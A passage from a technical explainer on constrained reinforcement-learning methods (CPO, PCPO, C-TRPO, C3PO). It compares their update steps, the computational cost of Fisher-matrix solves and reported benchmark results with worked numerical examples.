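| CPO | (−0.02, 0.07) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| PCPO, KL | (0.02, 0.03) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| PCPO, L² | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |

The L² projection lowers both parameters by the same amount, even though the second yields twice as much reward per unit of cost. This undoes all of TRPO's progress on the second parameter.

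### Why CPO's step gains more

CPO's larger gain is no accident of the numbers. It solves the linearised problem exactly, so no other step that respects both the trust region and the linearised limit can gain more. How much PCPO gives up is easiest to see by writing both updates in the same form. When the cost limit restricts the step, CPO and PCPO with KL projection both come to

x = −(c/s) H⁻¹b + t (H⁻¹g − (r/s) H⁻¹b)

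The first term moves the policy to the nearest point on the cost boundary, and the second moves it along the boundary towards higher reward. CPO and PCPO differ only in t. CPO sets it to 1/λ, which takes the step exactly to the edge of the trust region. PCPO keeps the TRPO value √(2δ/q), which reaches the edge for a step that ignores cost. In the example, t is 0.3 for CPO and 0.1 for PCPO, so PCPO moves a third as far along the boundary and leaves four fifths of the permitted divergence unused.

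Any advantage PCPO has must therefore come from outside the linearised problem. Its shorter steps may be safer. The bound on the surrogate's error grows with the square root of the divergence, so a step with a fifth of the divergence has about 45% of the error bound. But CPO would get the same benefit from a smaller δ. A more interesting possibility is that PCPO has an advantage when a policy is already over its limit.

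### Starting far above the limit

Suppose c is 0.30 instead of −0.05, the case in which CPO's recovery step left the policy 0.142 over its limit.

PCPO with KL projection applies the same formula as always. The reward step brings the predicted excess to 0.45, and the correction subtracts 0.36 units of H⁻¹b:

x = (0.10, 0.05) − 0.36 × (1, 0.25) = (−0.26, −0.04)

The linearised cost falls by 0.30 and the limit is met in a single update. The linearised reward falls by 0.34, so PCPO does not spare the agent a loss of reward. The divergence is ½ (0.26² + 4 × 0.04²) = 0.037, nearly four times δ. PCPO can return to the limit at once because the trust region applies only to its first step. (The L² projection goes to (−0.125, −0.175), with a divergence of 0.069 and a reward loss of 0.475.)

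If the gradients stayed the same, CPO's recovery step and the ordinary step after it would together lose 0.33 in reward. CPO and PCPO end up in almost the same place. CPO needs a second batch of runs to get there, but it uses that batch to remeasure the cost and gradients halfway, whereas PCPO relies on the first batch throughout.

The worst-case bounds in the paper reflect this difference. When the current policy is feasible, KL projection cannot leave the trust region, because projecting two points onto the same convex set never moves them further apart, and a feasible policy is its own projection. PCPO then has the same bound on cost as CPO. When the current policy is over its limit, Yang and colleagues show that the divergence can reach

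δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b)

and this sum replaces δ in the bound. The extra term is the divergence needed to remove an excess of c by the shortest route. For c = 0.30 it is 0.09/2.5 = 0.036, which gives a total of 0.046, so the actual 0.037 is within the bound. The permitted excess over the limit is about 2.1 times what it would be for a feasible policy.

The paper states a matching bound on the loss of reward, but the proof does not extend to an infeasible start because it assumes that the new policy's surrogate reward is no lower than the old policy's. That assumption holds for a feasible start but fails in the example, where the update lowers surrogate reward by 0.34. The bounds also cover only the KL projection, because an L² projection can increase KL divergence even though it never increases straight-line distance.

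The gap between the two methods widens as δ shrinks. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the value in the PCPO experiments, CPO can lower cost by at most 0.016 per update in the example. CPO would need 19 updates to remove an excess of 0.30, while PCPO would need one, with a divergence of 0.036, or 360 times δ. CPO's problem remains solvable when the violation is small, so Yang and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they describe it as infeasible whenever the current policy violates the constraint. But the largest violation that leaves it solvable is proportional to √δ, so CPO needs recovery steps much more often when δ is small.

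### Where each projection comes to rest

The choice of distance also affects where training ends. PCPO stops at a point on the cost boundary when the correction exactly cancels the reward step. With KL projection this requires

g = νb for some ν ≥ 0

which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum: to first order, no change raises reward without also raising cost. With L² projection the condition is H⁻¹g = νb instead, or g = νHb. The two agree only when b is an eigenvector of H, meaning that multiplying b by H changes its length but not its direction.

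With H = diag(1, 4) and b = (1, 1), the L² version can stop where g is a multiple of (1, 4). There, lowering the first parameter and raising the second by the same amount would increase reward without raising the constraint cost, but the update does not move in this direction.

L² projection can also lower reward before the updates stop. When the policy in the running example is exactly at its cost limit (c = 0), KL projection gives a step of (−0.02, 0.02), which raises reward by 0.02, while L² projection gives (0.025, −0.025), which lowers it by 0.025. Neither step changes cost. The reward step takes curvature into account but the L² correction doesn't, so subtracting the correction can leave a step that lowers reward.

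Yang and colleagues prove that, from a feasible policy, an update with KL projection improves reward if the smallest singular value of H is greater than Kη/2. Here K is a constant that limits how fast the reward gradient changes as the parameters move, and η = √(2δ/q). The singular values of H are the curvatures of the KL divergence along its principal directions. In the example, they are 1 and 4. If the singular value for a direction is very small, the parameters can move a long way in that direction with little effect on the policy's actions, according to the quadratic approximation. H⁻¹ magnifies movement in that direction, and the linear approximation of reward may not hold over such a distance.

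For L² projection, the theorem's conditions, that the largest singular value of H is at most 1 and that η is less than 2/K, are not enough. Dividing H by 4 in the example satisfies the first condition, and because reward is linear there, K can be small enough to satisfy the second. The L² update from c = 0 still points along (1, −1) and still reduces reward. The proof wrongly removes H⁻¹ from an inequality, a step that a bound on the largest singular value does not justify. The paper then derives a bound on the condition number of H, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, but writes the smallest singular value where its reciprocal belongs. Its advice to monitor the singular values and choose the projection accordingly is therefore well founded for KL projection but has little basis for L².

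### Several constraints

For problems with more than one cost, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting the policy onto each constraint in turn and repeating until it satisfies them all. One pass may not be enough because projecting onto the second constraint can make the policy violate the first again. If the linearised constraints have a common solution, the repeated projections approach such a solution.

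That solution need not be the nearest. Suppose the policy in the running example has a second limit that allows the second parameter to rise by at most 0.01. KL projection onto the original limit gives (0.02, 0.03), and projection onto the new one then gives (0.02, 0.01), which meets both limits and gains 0.04. Projecting in the opposite order gives (0.052, −0.002), which gains 0.048. The nearest policy that satisfies both limits is (0.04, 0.01), which gains 0.06, so an exact projection onto both limits together would have done better than either sequence. The paper's experiments did not test the alternating version, because each task had a single limit.

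### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues trained the point mass and the ant on the circle and gathering tasks from the CPO paper and added two traffic simulations. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights of a road network. It is rewarded for high throughput, and no light should stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, the agent steers a fleet of autonomous vehicles where lanes merge. The reward is again throughput, and the vehicles with human drivers should not crawl for more than 10 seconds. The traffic tasks have much larger observations, with 156 numbers in Grid and 141 in Bottleneck, compared with 9 for the point mass and 32 for the ant.

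The four robot tasks used the same limits as in the 2017 paper, and both traffic tasks had a limit of 0. Each method ran five times per task, without the predicted-risk margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost. All methods used δ = 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the value in the CPO experiments.

Across the tasks, Yang and colleagues report more than 3.5 times less constraint violation for PCPO than for the best earlier methods, and about 15% more reward. PCPO's violations were 66 times lower than CPO's on Point-Circle and 15 times lower on Point-Gather. These two ratios compare the total violation each method had accumulated by the time it reached the same reward, so they are not directly comparable with the overall figure. They also depend heavily on the denominator, because a modest absolute difference produces a large ratio when PCPO hardly violates the limit. On the traffic tasks,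 PCPO had 85% less violation than CPO in Grid and 5.42 times less in Bottleneck.

Yang and colleagues also compared PCPO with a learned multiplier and with fixed penalties, but showed those results only for the point mass. The learned multiplier made cost fluctuate, most visibly on Point-Circle, and choosing the fixed penalty took considerable effort. PCPO has no penalty or multiplier learning rate to set, which they consider a practical advantage. Users still have to choose the projection, and the better choice varied by task.

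L² projection generally satisfied the constraint better than KL projection, except on the two point-mass tasks, where it accumulated more violation. Its reward was less steady on Point-Circle and both ant tasks, while KL projection improved reward more smoothly on every task. Yang and colleagues explain these differences by arguing that the L² correction is poorly aligned with the reward step, whereas the KL correction depends on an accurate H⁻¹b, which is hard to compute when H is large or badly conditioned.

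That accuracy mattered a lot in Grid, where KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO did, even though TRPO ignores cost. Yang and colleagues traced the problem to the conjugate gradient method, which they had stopped after 10 iterations in all their experiments. H had a large condition number in Grid, so 10 iterations gave a poor estimate of the direction that lowers cost. With 20 iterations, both the error and the violations fell. The paper describes PCPO as the only method that learned constraint-satisfying policies on every task, but in Grid, where the limit was 0, that can be true only of the L² version.

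In the first of three further experiments on the source of PCPO's advantage, Yang and colleagues set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area. Only PCPO with KL projection achieved the highest reward while satisfying the constraint, and CPO needed more recovery steps. L² projection gave widely varying costs on Point-Circle and settled on a poor policy in Point-Gather, as one would expect from its different stopping condition.

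The second experiment removed CPO's line search at δ = 0.01. CPO then met its limit slightly sooner, but its reward varied more. PCPO has no line search, so CPO's line search could explain a small part of the difference in speed. However, Yang and colleagues suspected that the line search matters less at a smaller δ.

The third experiment cut each batch to 1% of its original size, or 500 steps, which is only ten runs on Point-Circle. Both methods became more erratic, but PCPO still earned more reward than CPO and satisfied the constraint better. This is reassuring because PCPO may move the policy far outside the trust region based on a single batch.

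The results are consistent with PCPO gaining mainly from faster recovery. The small δ limited every recovery step that CPO took, but it did not limit PCPO's corrections. On the traffic tasks, any policy with a positive cost exceeded the limit, so recovery was needed almost constantly. The paper does not test this explanation directly by giving CPO a larger δ for its recovery steps alone, so some of the reported advantage may come from the choice of δ.

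In the FOCOPS paper, Zhang and colleagues object that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO and that it uses second-order approximations in both of its steps. The first objection is hard to dismiss, since the PCPO paper itself claims only "comparable or superior" performance on individual tasks. The second does not apply to PCPO with L² projection, because the projection step then uses no curvature.

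Later comparisons also depend on the code. The PCPO implementation in OmniSafe (2023) computes H⁻¹g and then multiplies it by H again, so the reward step follows g itself. In the running example, this makes the reward step (0.10, 0.20), with a divergence of 0.085 instead of 0.01. The code still applies the correction for the intended step, so the combined update is (0.02, 0.18) and raises the cost by 0.20, four times what the limit allows. A line search, absent from the original method, then has to shorten the step. Scores from this code are therefore weak evidence about the update that Yang and colleagues proposed. They include the return of 1,729 that *CSPO* reports for PCPO on a simulated ant, compared with 3,056 for CPO. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher return for PCPO than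 for CPO on three of five tasks, but PCPO exceeded the cost limit on all three.

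## The cost of inverting the Fisher matrix

The updates of CPO and PCPO both need H⁻¹g, and CPO and the KL version of PCPO also need H⁻¹b. In the running example H had two rows, so finding these vectors meant dividing by 1 and by 4. A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more, and H has a row and a column for each. The usual implementations of CPO never invert H, or even store it, and in most published timings they run about as fast as first-order methods. The size of H is still the usual argument against second-order methods, and *CAPSULE* (2026), a paper on correcting unsafe actions, is typical in attributing a substantial computational overhead to CPO.

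### What direct inversion would take

CPO's ant policy takes 32 inputs, passes them through layers of 64 and 32 units and produces 8 outputs. It has 2,112 + 2,080 + 264 weights and biases, and 8 separate variances bring the total to 4,464 parameters, so H has about 20 million entries. The memory for H grows with the square of the number of parameters, n, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube. The figures in the table are based on 4 bytes per entry, n³ operations and a processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second.

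| Policy | Parameters n | Entries in H | Memory | Time to invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's ant | 4,464 | 20 million | 80 megabytes | 0.009 seconds |
| Medium network | 1 million | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 28 hours |
| Language model | 7 billion | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 196 million terabytes | 1.1 billion years |

Achiam and colleagues call inversion "impractically expensive" for high-dimensional policies. This is true of the lower two rows of the table but not, at least on current hardware, of the policies they trained. For the ant, building H takes longer than inverting it. Each state in the batch contributes 8 × 20 million multiplications, so a batch of 100,000 needs about 16 trillion, or about 180 times n³. The processor in the table would still finish in about two seconds. At a million parameters, a single update would take more than a day.

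### Solving for the direction without the matrix

The conjugate gradient method finds H⁻¹g by solving Hx = g for x, using only products of H with vectors. Schulman and colleagues describe an efficient way to compute these products. For each state, H has the form JᵀMJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and M is a small matrix for the action distribution (8 × 8 for the ant's average actions). To multiply H by a vector v, the code first computes Jv, which is how the outputs would change if the parameters moved along v. It then multiplies the result by M, and finally by Jᵀ using backpropagation, as in ordinary training, so it never stores anything larger than a list of n numbers.

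Most code uses a simpler method, automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to every operation in a program. The code computes the gradient of the KL divergence, takes its dot product with v to get a single number, and differentiates that number to get Hv. Either way, computing Hv takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

The conjugate gradient method starts from x = 0. It keeps a residual ρ = g − Hx, which measures how far the equation is from holding, and a search direction p, which at first equals g. Each iteration has three steps:

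1. Compute the product Hp.
2. Move x by a·p, where a = ρᵀρ / pᵀHp, and subtract a·Hp from the residual.
3. Set the next direction to the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction. The multiple is the new ρᵀρ divided by the old one.

The third step keeps the search from undoing earlier progress. In the running example, the first iteration gives x = (0.294, 0.588) and the second gives (1, 0.5), which is exactly H⁻¹g. With n parameters and no rounding error, the method needs at most n iterations. For the ant that could mean 4,464 iterations, but implementations usually stop after 10, or earlier if the residual is tiny. Schulman and colleagues found that running more than 10 did not make the policy improve faster.

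How good the answer is after j iterations depends on the condition number of H, written ω here. A standard bound on the relative error, measured by H, is

2 × ((√ω − 1)/(√ω + 1))ʲ

For ω = 100, the bound is 27% after 10 iterations and 4% after 20. For ω = 10,000, it is above 100% after both 10 and 20 iterations, so it guarantees nothing.

Damping replaces H with H + βI, which makes the problem easier to solve. In code, each product returns Hv + βv instead of Hv. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026), a paper on unconstrained policy updates, uses β = 0.1 and at most 10 iterations for TRPO. If the curvatures in H range from 0.001 to 10, the condition number ω is 10,000. Damping of 0.1 lowers it to 100, but the solution then moves about a hundred times less in the direction with the lowest curvature.

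*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that damping may matter most when a policy has many more parameters than the batch has samples. With 8 action dimensions, each state gives information about at most 8 directions in parameter space, not counting the variances, so a batch of 10,000 states covers at most about 80,000 directions. If the policy has a million parameters, the estimated H is zero along the remaining directions and has no inverse. Yang and colleagues assume that H has an inverse, which damping guarantees.

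This step is commonly called "Hessian inversion", after the matrix of second derivatives, H, but the code only approximates the inversion. Limiting the number of iterations and adding damping both pull the answer, x, towards the plain gradient, g. After one iteration, x is a multiple of g, and very strong damping has the same effect.

### How many solves an update needs

An update needs a separate conjugate gradient solve for each vector it multiplies by H⁻¹. CPO needs one solve for the reward gradient g and one for each constraint gradient b, because it uses H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b to calculate the multiplier ν. The primal-dual baseline that Achiam and colleagues built already has a value for ν when it computes the step, so it needs only one solve, for H⁻¹(g − νb).

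| Update | Solves with m constraints | Fisher products, 1 constraint | Fisher products, 9 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, or TRPO with a learned multiplier | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| CPO | m + 1 | 20 | 100 |
| PCPO, KL | m + 1 | 20 | 100 |
| PCPO, L² | 1 | 10 | 10 |

These counts are upper limits, assuming 10 iterations per solve. If the TRPO step meets the cost limit, both CPO and PCPO can use it without solving for H⁻¹b. *CAPSULE* lists PCPO as needing more computation than CPO, but by these counts PCPO never needs more solves, and it doesn't use a line search.

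Each attempt in CPO's line search evaluates the policy on the batch without computing gradients. An evaluation takes roughly a third as much compute as a gradient, so a step accepted at the first attempt adds little, while 20 attempts take about as much compute as seven gradients.

For one constraint, CPO computes two gradients and 20 products, or about 22 gradients' worth of work before the line search. Schulman and colleagues computed TRPO's products on a tenth of the data, since H only measures distance and a rough estimate is enough. TRPO's 10 products then took about as much work as one gradient, whereas before they had taken more than 90% of the computation. The same subsampling reduces CPO's total to about four gradients' worth of work. A first-order method such as PPO commonly goes over the whole batch ten times, which takes ten gradients' worth. Whether a first-order method needs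 fewer operations per update therefore depends on the settings.

### What an inaccurate solve does to the constraint

In the FOCOPS paper, Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error in CPO: sampling from a finite batch, the linear and quadratic Taylor approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. They write that FOCOPS eliminates the last two. This is clearly true of the conjugate gradient method, which P3O also avoids, since neither FOCOPS nor P3O has to solve a linear system in H.

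First-order methods avoid only part of the error from Taylor approximations. They recompute the gradient after every small step, so they don't extrapolate a single gradient across the whole update. But they stop after a limited number of steps, before reaching an exact solution, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own approximations are accurate only near the old policy. First-order methods also don't reduce sampling error or the error from using the old policy's states, which is not on the list.

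It is less obvious how much harm the conjugate gradient error does. Suppose the solver returns a vector w instead of H⁻¹b. PCPO subtracts the multiple of w that removes the predicted excess cost, and it can compute that multiple from bᵀw. The linearised cost then lands exactly on the limit, however poor w is, provided bᵀw is positive. But the error changes the direction of the correction, so the policy moves further than it needs to. After one iteration, w is a multiple of b, and the KL projection becomes the L² projection. When the policy in the running example was 0.30 over its limit, this raised the divergence of the update from 0.037 to 0.069. The linear prediction of cost then has to hold over a greater distance.

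Stopping early also makes CPO take recovery steps more often. The estimate of s = bᵀH⁻¹b approaches the true value from below, and in the example it is 0.8 after one iteration, while the true value is 1.25. CPO would then calculate its largest achievable cost reduction as 0.126, when the true figure is 0.158. If a policy were 0.14 over its limit, CPO would take a recovery step that ignores reward, although an ordinary step could have met the limit.

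The best-documented case of solver error in these papers is the traffic task Grid, where Yang and colleagues traced the constraint violations of PCPO with KL projection to too few solver iterations. The Grid policy had two layers of 16 units and about 2,800 parameters below its output layer, so H was small enough for a direct solve and its size was not the cause of the violations.

The solver's accuracy also can't be the whole explanation, because the L² projection, which amounts to a single iteration for the cost direction, satisfied the constraint better than 10 iterations did. The usual cap of 10 comes from TRPO, which only needs a direction that improves reward and has a line search to reject bad steps. PCPO relies on H⁻¹b for its correction and has no line search.

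### Measured running times

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems such as power scheduling and inventory management, timed CPO, FOCOPS and P3O on the same type of machine. Across eleven environments, the training times of CPO and P3O differed by at most 9%. FOCOPS was faster than CPO in four environments, by up to 27%, equally fast in one and slower in six. In a model of an air separation plant, FOCOPS took 13.57 hours to train and CPO took 2.42. FOCOPS does not use curvature, so curvature calculations cannot explain its longer training time.

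Running times are just as close in other comparisons. In *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (2023), CPO trained in 68.7 seconds on a cart-pole task, against 75.2 for CUP, a first-order method that also projects its updates. CPO was slower on two other tasks, taking 98.6 seconds against 81.4 on one and 288.8 against 239.4 on the other. For training without constraints, *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* measured TRPO's running time at 0.95 to 1.03 times PPO's on six simulated robot tasks.

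Network size does matter on some hardware. OmniSafe's *Efficiency* page compares CPO with PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a learned multiplier) in four libraries. The task was to steer a simple robot past hazards to a goal. The figures are in seconds per epoch of 20,000 steps.

| Library | PPO-Lagrangian, 64 × 64 units | CPO, 64 × 64 units | PPO-Lagrangian, 1,024 × 1,024 units | CPO, 1,024 × 1,024 units |
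|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-starter-agents (no GPU) | 51.6 | 50.7 | 64.0 | 83.1 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms (no GPU) | 46.3 | 47.2 | 107.5 | 134.1 |
| SafePO (GPU) | 15.9 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| OmniSafe (GPU) | 10.6 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 12.3 |

With the small network, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian took almost the same time. With the large one, CPO was 25–30% slower in the two libraries that don't use a graphics processor (GPU) and slightly faster in the two that do. The test allowed only one update pass, which removes much of PPO's usual work and so probably makes PPO-Lagrangian look faster than it normally is. The documentation attributes CPO's slowdown to computing a Hessian matrix, but the code can only have computed products of H with vectors. The large network has about 1.1 million parameters, so the full matrix would fill about 5 terabytes, roughly 200 times the memory of the 24-gigabyte GPU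 in the test.

The differences are so small partly because simulating the environment often takes longer than updating the policy. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safer exploration, adds a TRPO step to each update of an existing algorithm. This raised the update time from 4 to 5.5 seconds and the total run time from 85 to 100 minutes, most of it still spent collecting data. With a faster simulator, the update would take up a larger share of the run time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also notes that TRPO still requires considerable computation with conjugate gradients, because the amount grows with the size of the policy, the batch and the number of iterations.

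The number of constraints also affects running time. In timings from *LOCU* (2026), a second-order method for problems with many constraints, TRPO with a learned multiplier finished 4–13% sooner than PPO with a learned multiplier on a task with few constraints, and 24–28% sooner with nine. *LOCU* itself took 46% longer with nine constraints than with few, as one would expect if each constraint requires another solve. With nine, it was 11% slower than the faster of the two PPO versions.

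For language models, the argument is based on operation counts. A conjugate gradient solve for 7 billion parameters has to hold four vectors of 28 gigabytes each: x, ρ, p and Hp. Adam, a standard first-order optimiser, already keeps two vectors of that length. The solve never stores the full matrix H, which would take an impossible 196 million terabytes. Computation is a heavier burden than memory, because every iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient, and 10 iterations may not be enough if H is badly conditioned.

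### A cheaper approximation of the inverse

An alternative to conjugate gradients is to approximate H with a matrix that is easier to invert. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) ignores the interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of H with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse for the whole layer. For the ant policy, the small matrices for all layers contain about 11,600 numbers in total, compared with 20 million in H. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, inversion takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁸.

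Researchers had used K-FAC in ordinary reinforcement learning since 2017. Lim and Yoo (2025) describe their method, KFCPO, as the first to apply it to safe reinforcement learning. They update the small matrices from each minibatch, recompute the inverses every 10 steps, and undo any minibatch update whose KL divergence is too large. They keep separate estimates of H for reward and cost, although by their own definition H depends only on the policy.

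Lim and Yoo tested KFCPO on four navigation tasks with three random seeds each. On the two harder tasks, which involve pressing the right button among several, only KFCPO stayed within the cost limit. On the easier task with the point robot, KFCPO stayed within the limit with an average cost of 21.46. CPO earned more reward on that task but exceeded the limit with an average cost of 28.05.

Lim and Yoo blame the violations by CPO and PCPO partly on conjugate gradient error. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of that error, because KFCPO also changes how the update combines the reward and cost gradients, and it starts to favour reducing cost before the policy reaches the limit. A more direct test would run CPO unchanged except for an exact solve. This should be feasible for the point robot on the easier task, where the policy has about 8,200 parameters and H would take up only about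 270 megabytes. The experiments also don't show whether K-FAC saves time, since Lim and Yoo compared reward and cost but not running time, and hardware limits kept them to networks with two layers of 64 units.

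## Reshaping the trust region so that it contains only safe policies

CPO keeps TRPO's trust region and cuts off the part beyond the linearised cost limit. The cut has no effect until the limit is close enough to restrict the step. In the running example, the TRPO step raises cost by 0.15. If the policy had a margin of 0.15 instead of 0.05, CPO would take that whole step and reach the limit in one update. Later updates then tend to target the boundary, where a small estimation error is enough to put the policy over its limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) attributes CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit to this late reaction and to noisy cost advantages. Its method, constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), changes how the trust region measures distance, so that a change in cost adds more distance when the policy is near its limit.

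### Building the limit into the distance

Let m = −c be the current policy's margin below the limit, and let u be the surrogate change in its cost return. C-TRPO maximises the usual reward surrogate under a single constraint:

average KL(π ‖ πₖ) + β ( φ(m − u) − φ(m) + φ′(m) u ) ≤ δ

Here φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as its argument falls to zero, and β sets the strength of the barrier. The expression in brackets is the gap between φ at the new margin and the tangent to φ at the old one. It is zero if cost does not change and positive otherwise.

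With φ(x) = −log x, the gap grows without bound as the new policy's surrogate cost approaches d. It is 0.19 for a step that uses half the margin and 3.6 for one that uses 99% of it. Milosevic and colleagues used φ(x) = x log x in their experiments, where it performed better. This barrier is weaker because the gap is only m at the limit, and the method has to define it as infinite beyond that. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, a policy with a margin of 0.05 cannot reach the limit in one update, but a policy with a margin below 0.01 might. Both versions exclude every policy whose surrogate cost is above the limit.

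### The step it produces

Like TRPO, C-TRPO replaces the divergence with a quadratic approximation. The barrier adds one term to the Fisher matrix:

H_C = H + w bbᵀ, where w = β φ″(m)

For x log x, φ″(m) is 1/m, so the weight w is β/m. Since xᵀbbᵀx = (bᵀx)², the new trust region is

½ xᵀHx + (w/2)(bᵀx)² ≤ δ

A predicted change in cost now uses up some of the permitted divergence, and it uses more as the margin shrinks. The step is TRPO's formula with H_C in place of H:

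x = √(2δ / gᵀH_C⁻¹g) H_C⁻¹g

A standard formula for the inverse of a matrix with one such added term gives

H_C⁻¹g = H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν = wr/(1 + ws)

C-TRPO's step directions belong to the same family as CPO's, but it sets the weight ν on the cost gradient differently. In CPO, ν is zero until the cost limit restricts the step. In C-TRPO, ν is positive from the start whenever the reward step would raise cost, and as the margin disappears it rises towards r/s, the value at which the step runs parallel to the cost boundary.

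In the running example, a weight of 4 corresponds to β = 0.2, because the margin is 0.05. Then ν = 4 × 1.5/(1 + 4 × 1.25) = 1, H_C⁻¹g = (0, 0.25), and the step is (0, 0.05). The recommended β = 1 gives a weight of 20.

| Update | Step | Reward gain | Cost rise (0.05 allowed) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | (−0.02, 0.07) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| C-TRPO, β = 0.2 | (0, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
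| C-TRPO, β = 1 | (−0.042, 0.058) | 0.073 | 0.016 | 0.0075 |

With β = 0.2, C-TRPO raises cost as much as CPO does but gains less reward, because the barrier takes up half of the permitted divergence. The quadratic approximation also understates the barrier near the limit. The exact divergence of the step (0, 0.05) is 0.015, so the line search would reject it. Multiplying the step by 0.8 makes it acceptable, with a reward gain of 0.08 and a cost rise of 0.04.

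The stronger barrier slows the approach to the cost limit but also reduces the reward gained. If the margin were 0.15, C-TRPO with β = 1 would propose a step that raises cost by 0.036 and reward by 0.089. CPO would propose one that raises cost by the full 0.15 and reward by 0.20.

With the x log x barrier, the right value of β depends on the units of cost. Measuring cost in units a hundred times smaller makes the barrier a hundred times stronger, so β = 1 is a sensible default only for costs on a similar scale to those in the experiments. The logarithmic barrier does not have this problem because it depends only on the fraction of the margin that a step uses.

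C-TRPO needs one conjugate gradient solve where CPO needs two, since the code can compute H_C v as Hv + w b(bᵀv). Each additional cost limit adds another term of the form w b bᵀ to H_C but doesn't require another solve.

### Recovery and the guarantee

The barrier is undefined for a policy whose cost already exceeds the limit d, which can happen through estimation error or an unsafe start. C-TRPO then uses CPO's recovery steps, which ignore reward, until the cost falls below a stricter threshold. Milosevic and colleagues chose a stricter threshold because they found that policies starting from an unsafe position could get stuck at the boundary. They set it at 80% of the limit in their experiments, so for a limit of 25, the cost would have to fall below 20 before normal updates resumed.

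The worst-case bound on cost is the same as CPO's, but with a smaller δ, because the barrier uses up part of the permitted divergence. If the barrier uses half of δ, the bound's error term shrinks by about 29%, which makes little difference because the bound is so loose.

Milosevic and colleagues prove a much stronger result for an idealised version of the method. A policy that starts strictly within its limit never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe return. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, exact gradients and costs, finitely many states and actions, and a parameterisation that can represent every policy. A table of action probabilities can meet the last condition, but a neural network of ordinary size generally does not. The theorem also shows that the barrier need not keep the final policy away from the limit, whereas adding a fixed log-barrier penalty to the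 reward changes the problem's solution.

### What C-TRPO achieved

The experiments used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, with five seeds and 10 million steps each. Four are locomotion tasks, which reward distance travelled and penalise high speed, and four are navigation tasks, which reward reaching goals and penalise unsafe states. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine methods: CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, P3O, CUP, the log-barrier method IPO, and three methods with learned multipliers. The last column of the table shows how far the average cost exceeded the limit, summed over all training updates.

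| Task | Return | Final cost (limit 25) | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,834 | 20.0 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 | 12.2 | 186 |
| Hopper | 1,669 | 20.4 | 1,056 |
| Racecar, circle | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 |
| Point, goal | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |
| Point, push | 0.9 | 27.1 | 2,626 |
| Car, button | 1.0 | 36.8 | 6,300 |

CPO accumulated 11 times as much violation as C-TRPO on the half-cheetah, 5 times as much on the ant and 3 times as much on the hopper, with almost the same returns. CPO had less violation on the humanoid, and the two methods were within 4% of each other on three of the four navigation tasks. C-TRPO also finished above the limit on those three tasks, so Milosevic and colleagues' description of it as safe at the end of training holds only for the average across tasks. P3O had lower total violation overall but earned less reward.

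Milosevic and colleagues also gave CPO the stricter recovery threshold to test whether it explained the improvement. The threshold reduced CPO's violations, but C-TRPO had fewer even without it, so the barrier itself contributes to safety. The barrier also depends on good cost estimates. When they added noise to the cost critic on the ant task, violations rose with the noise. Returns on that task held up for β up to 1 and fell for larger values, partly because the estimated barrier is noisier than the KL divergence.

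### A first-order version

C-TRPO still needs a second-order step and a separate recovery phase. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, remove both. Their new method, C3PO, starts from the logarithmic barrier, where limiting the barrier term is the same as limiting the fraction of the margin that an update may use. C3PO sets this fraction f directly:

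maximise E[ A(s, a) ] − κ max(0, u − f m)

The method uses PPO's clipping instead of the KL constraint. If the policy is over its limit, so that m is negative, the method replaces f m with m, and the penalty pushes the update to remove the whole violation. When f = 1, the update is the same as P3O's.

Milosevic and colleagues used f = 0.05, so a policy with no cost and a limit of 25 may add 1.25 to its cost in the first update, then 5% of the remaining gap in each later update. If it used its full allowance every time, it would reach 90% of the limit after about 45 updates. The aim is to follow the central path, the series of solutions obtained by gradually weakening a barrier. Milosevic et al. argue that a policy that reaches the boundary too early can get stuck where it is safe but earns little reward.

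C3PO was within the limit at the end of training on six of the same eight tasks, again with five seeds. On all four locomotion tasks, its final cost was between 1.2 and 15.0, at least 40% below the limit. Its return on the half-cheetah was 2,458, against 2,841 for C-TRPO in the same comparison. On the point robot's goal task, it had a higher return than C-TRPO (23.8 against 19.3) but also a higher cost (37.9 against 23.3). The results support C3PO as a simple alternative to other PPO-based penalty methods, but they don't show a clear improvement on C-TRPO. The figures for C-TRPO also differ between the two papers. On the goal task, C-TRPO's final cost is above the limit in one paper and below it in the other, although CPO's figures are identical in both.

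### An update that always has a solution

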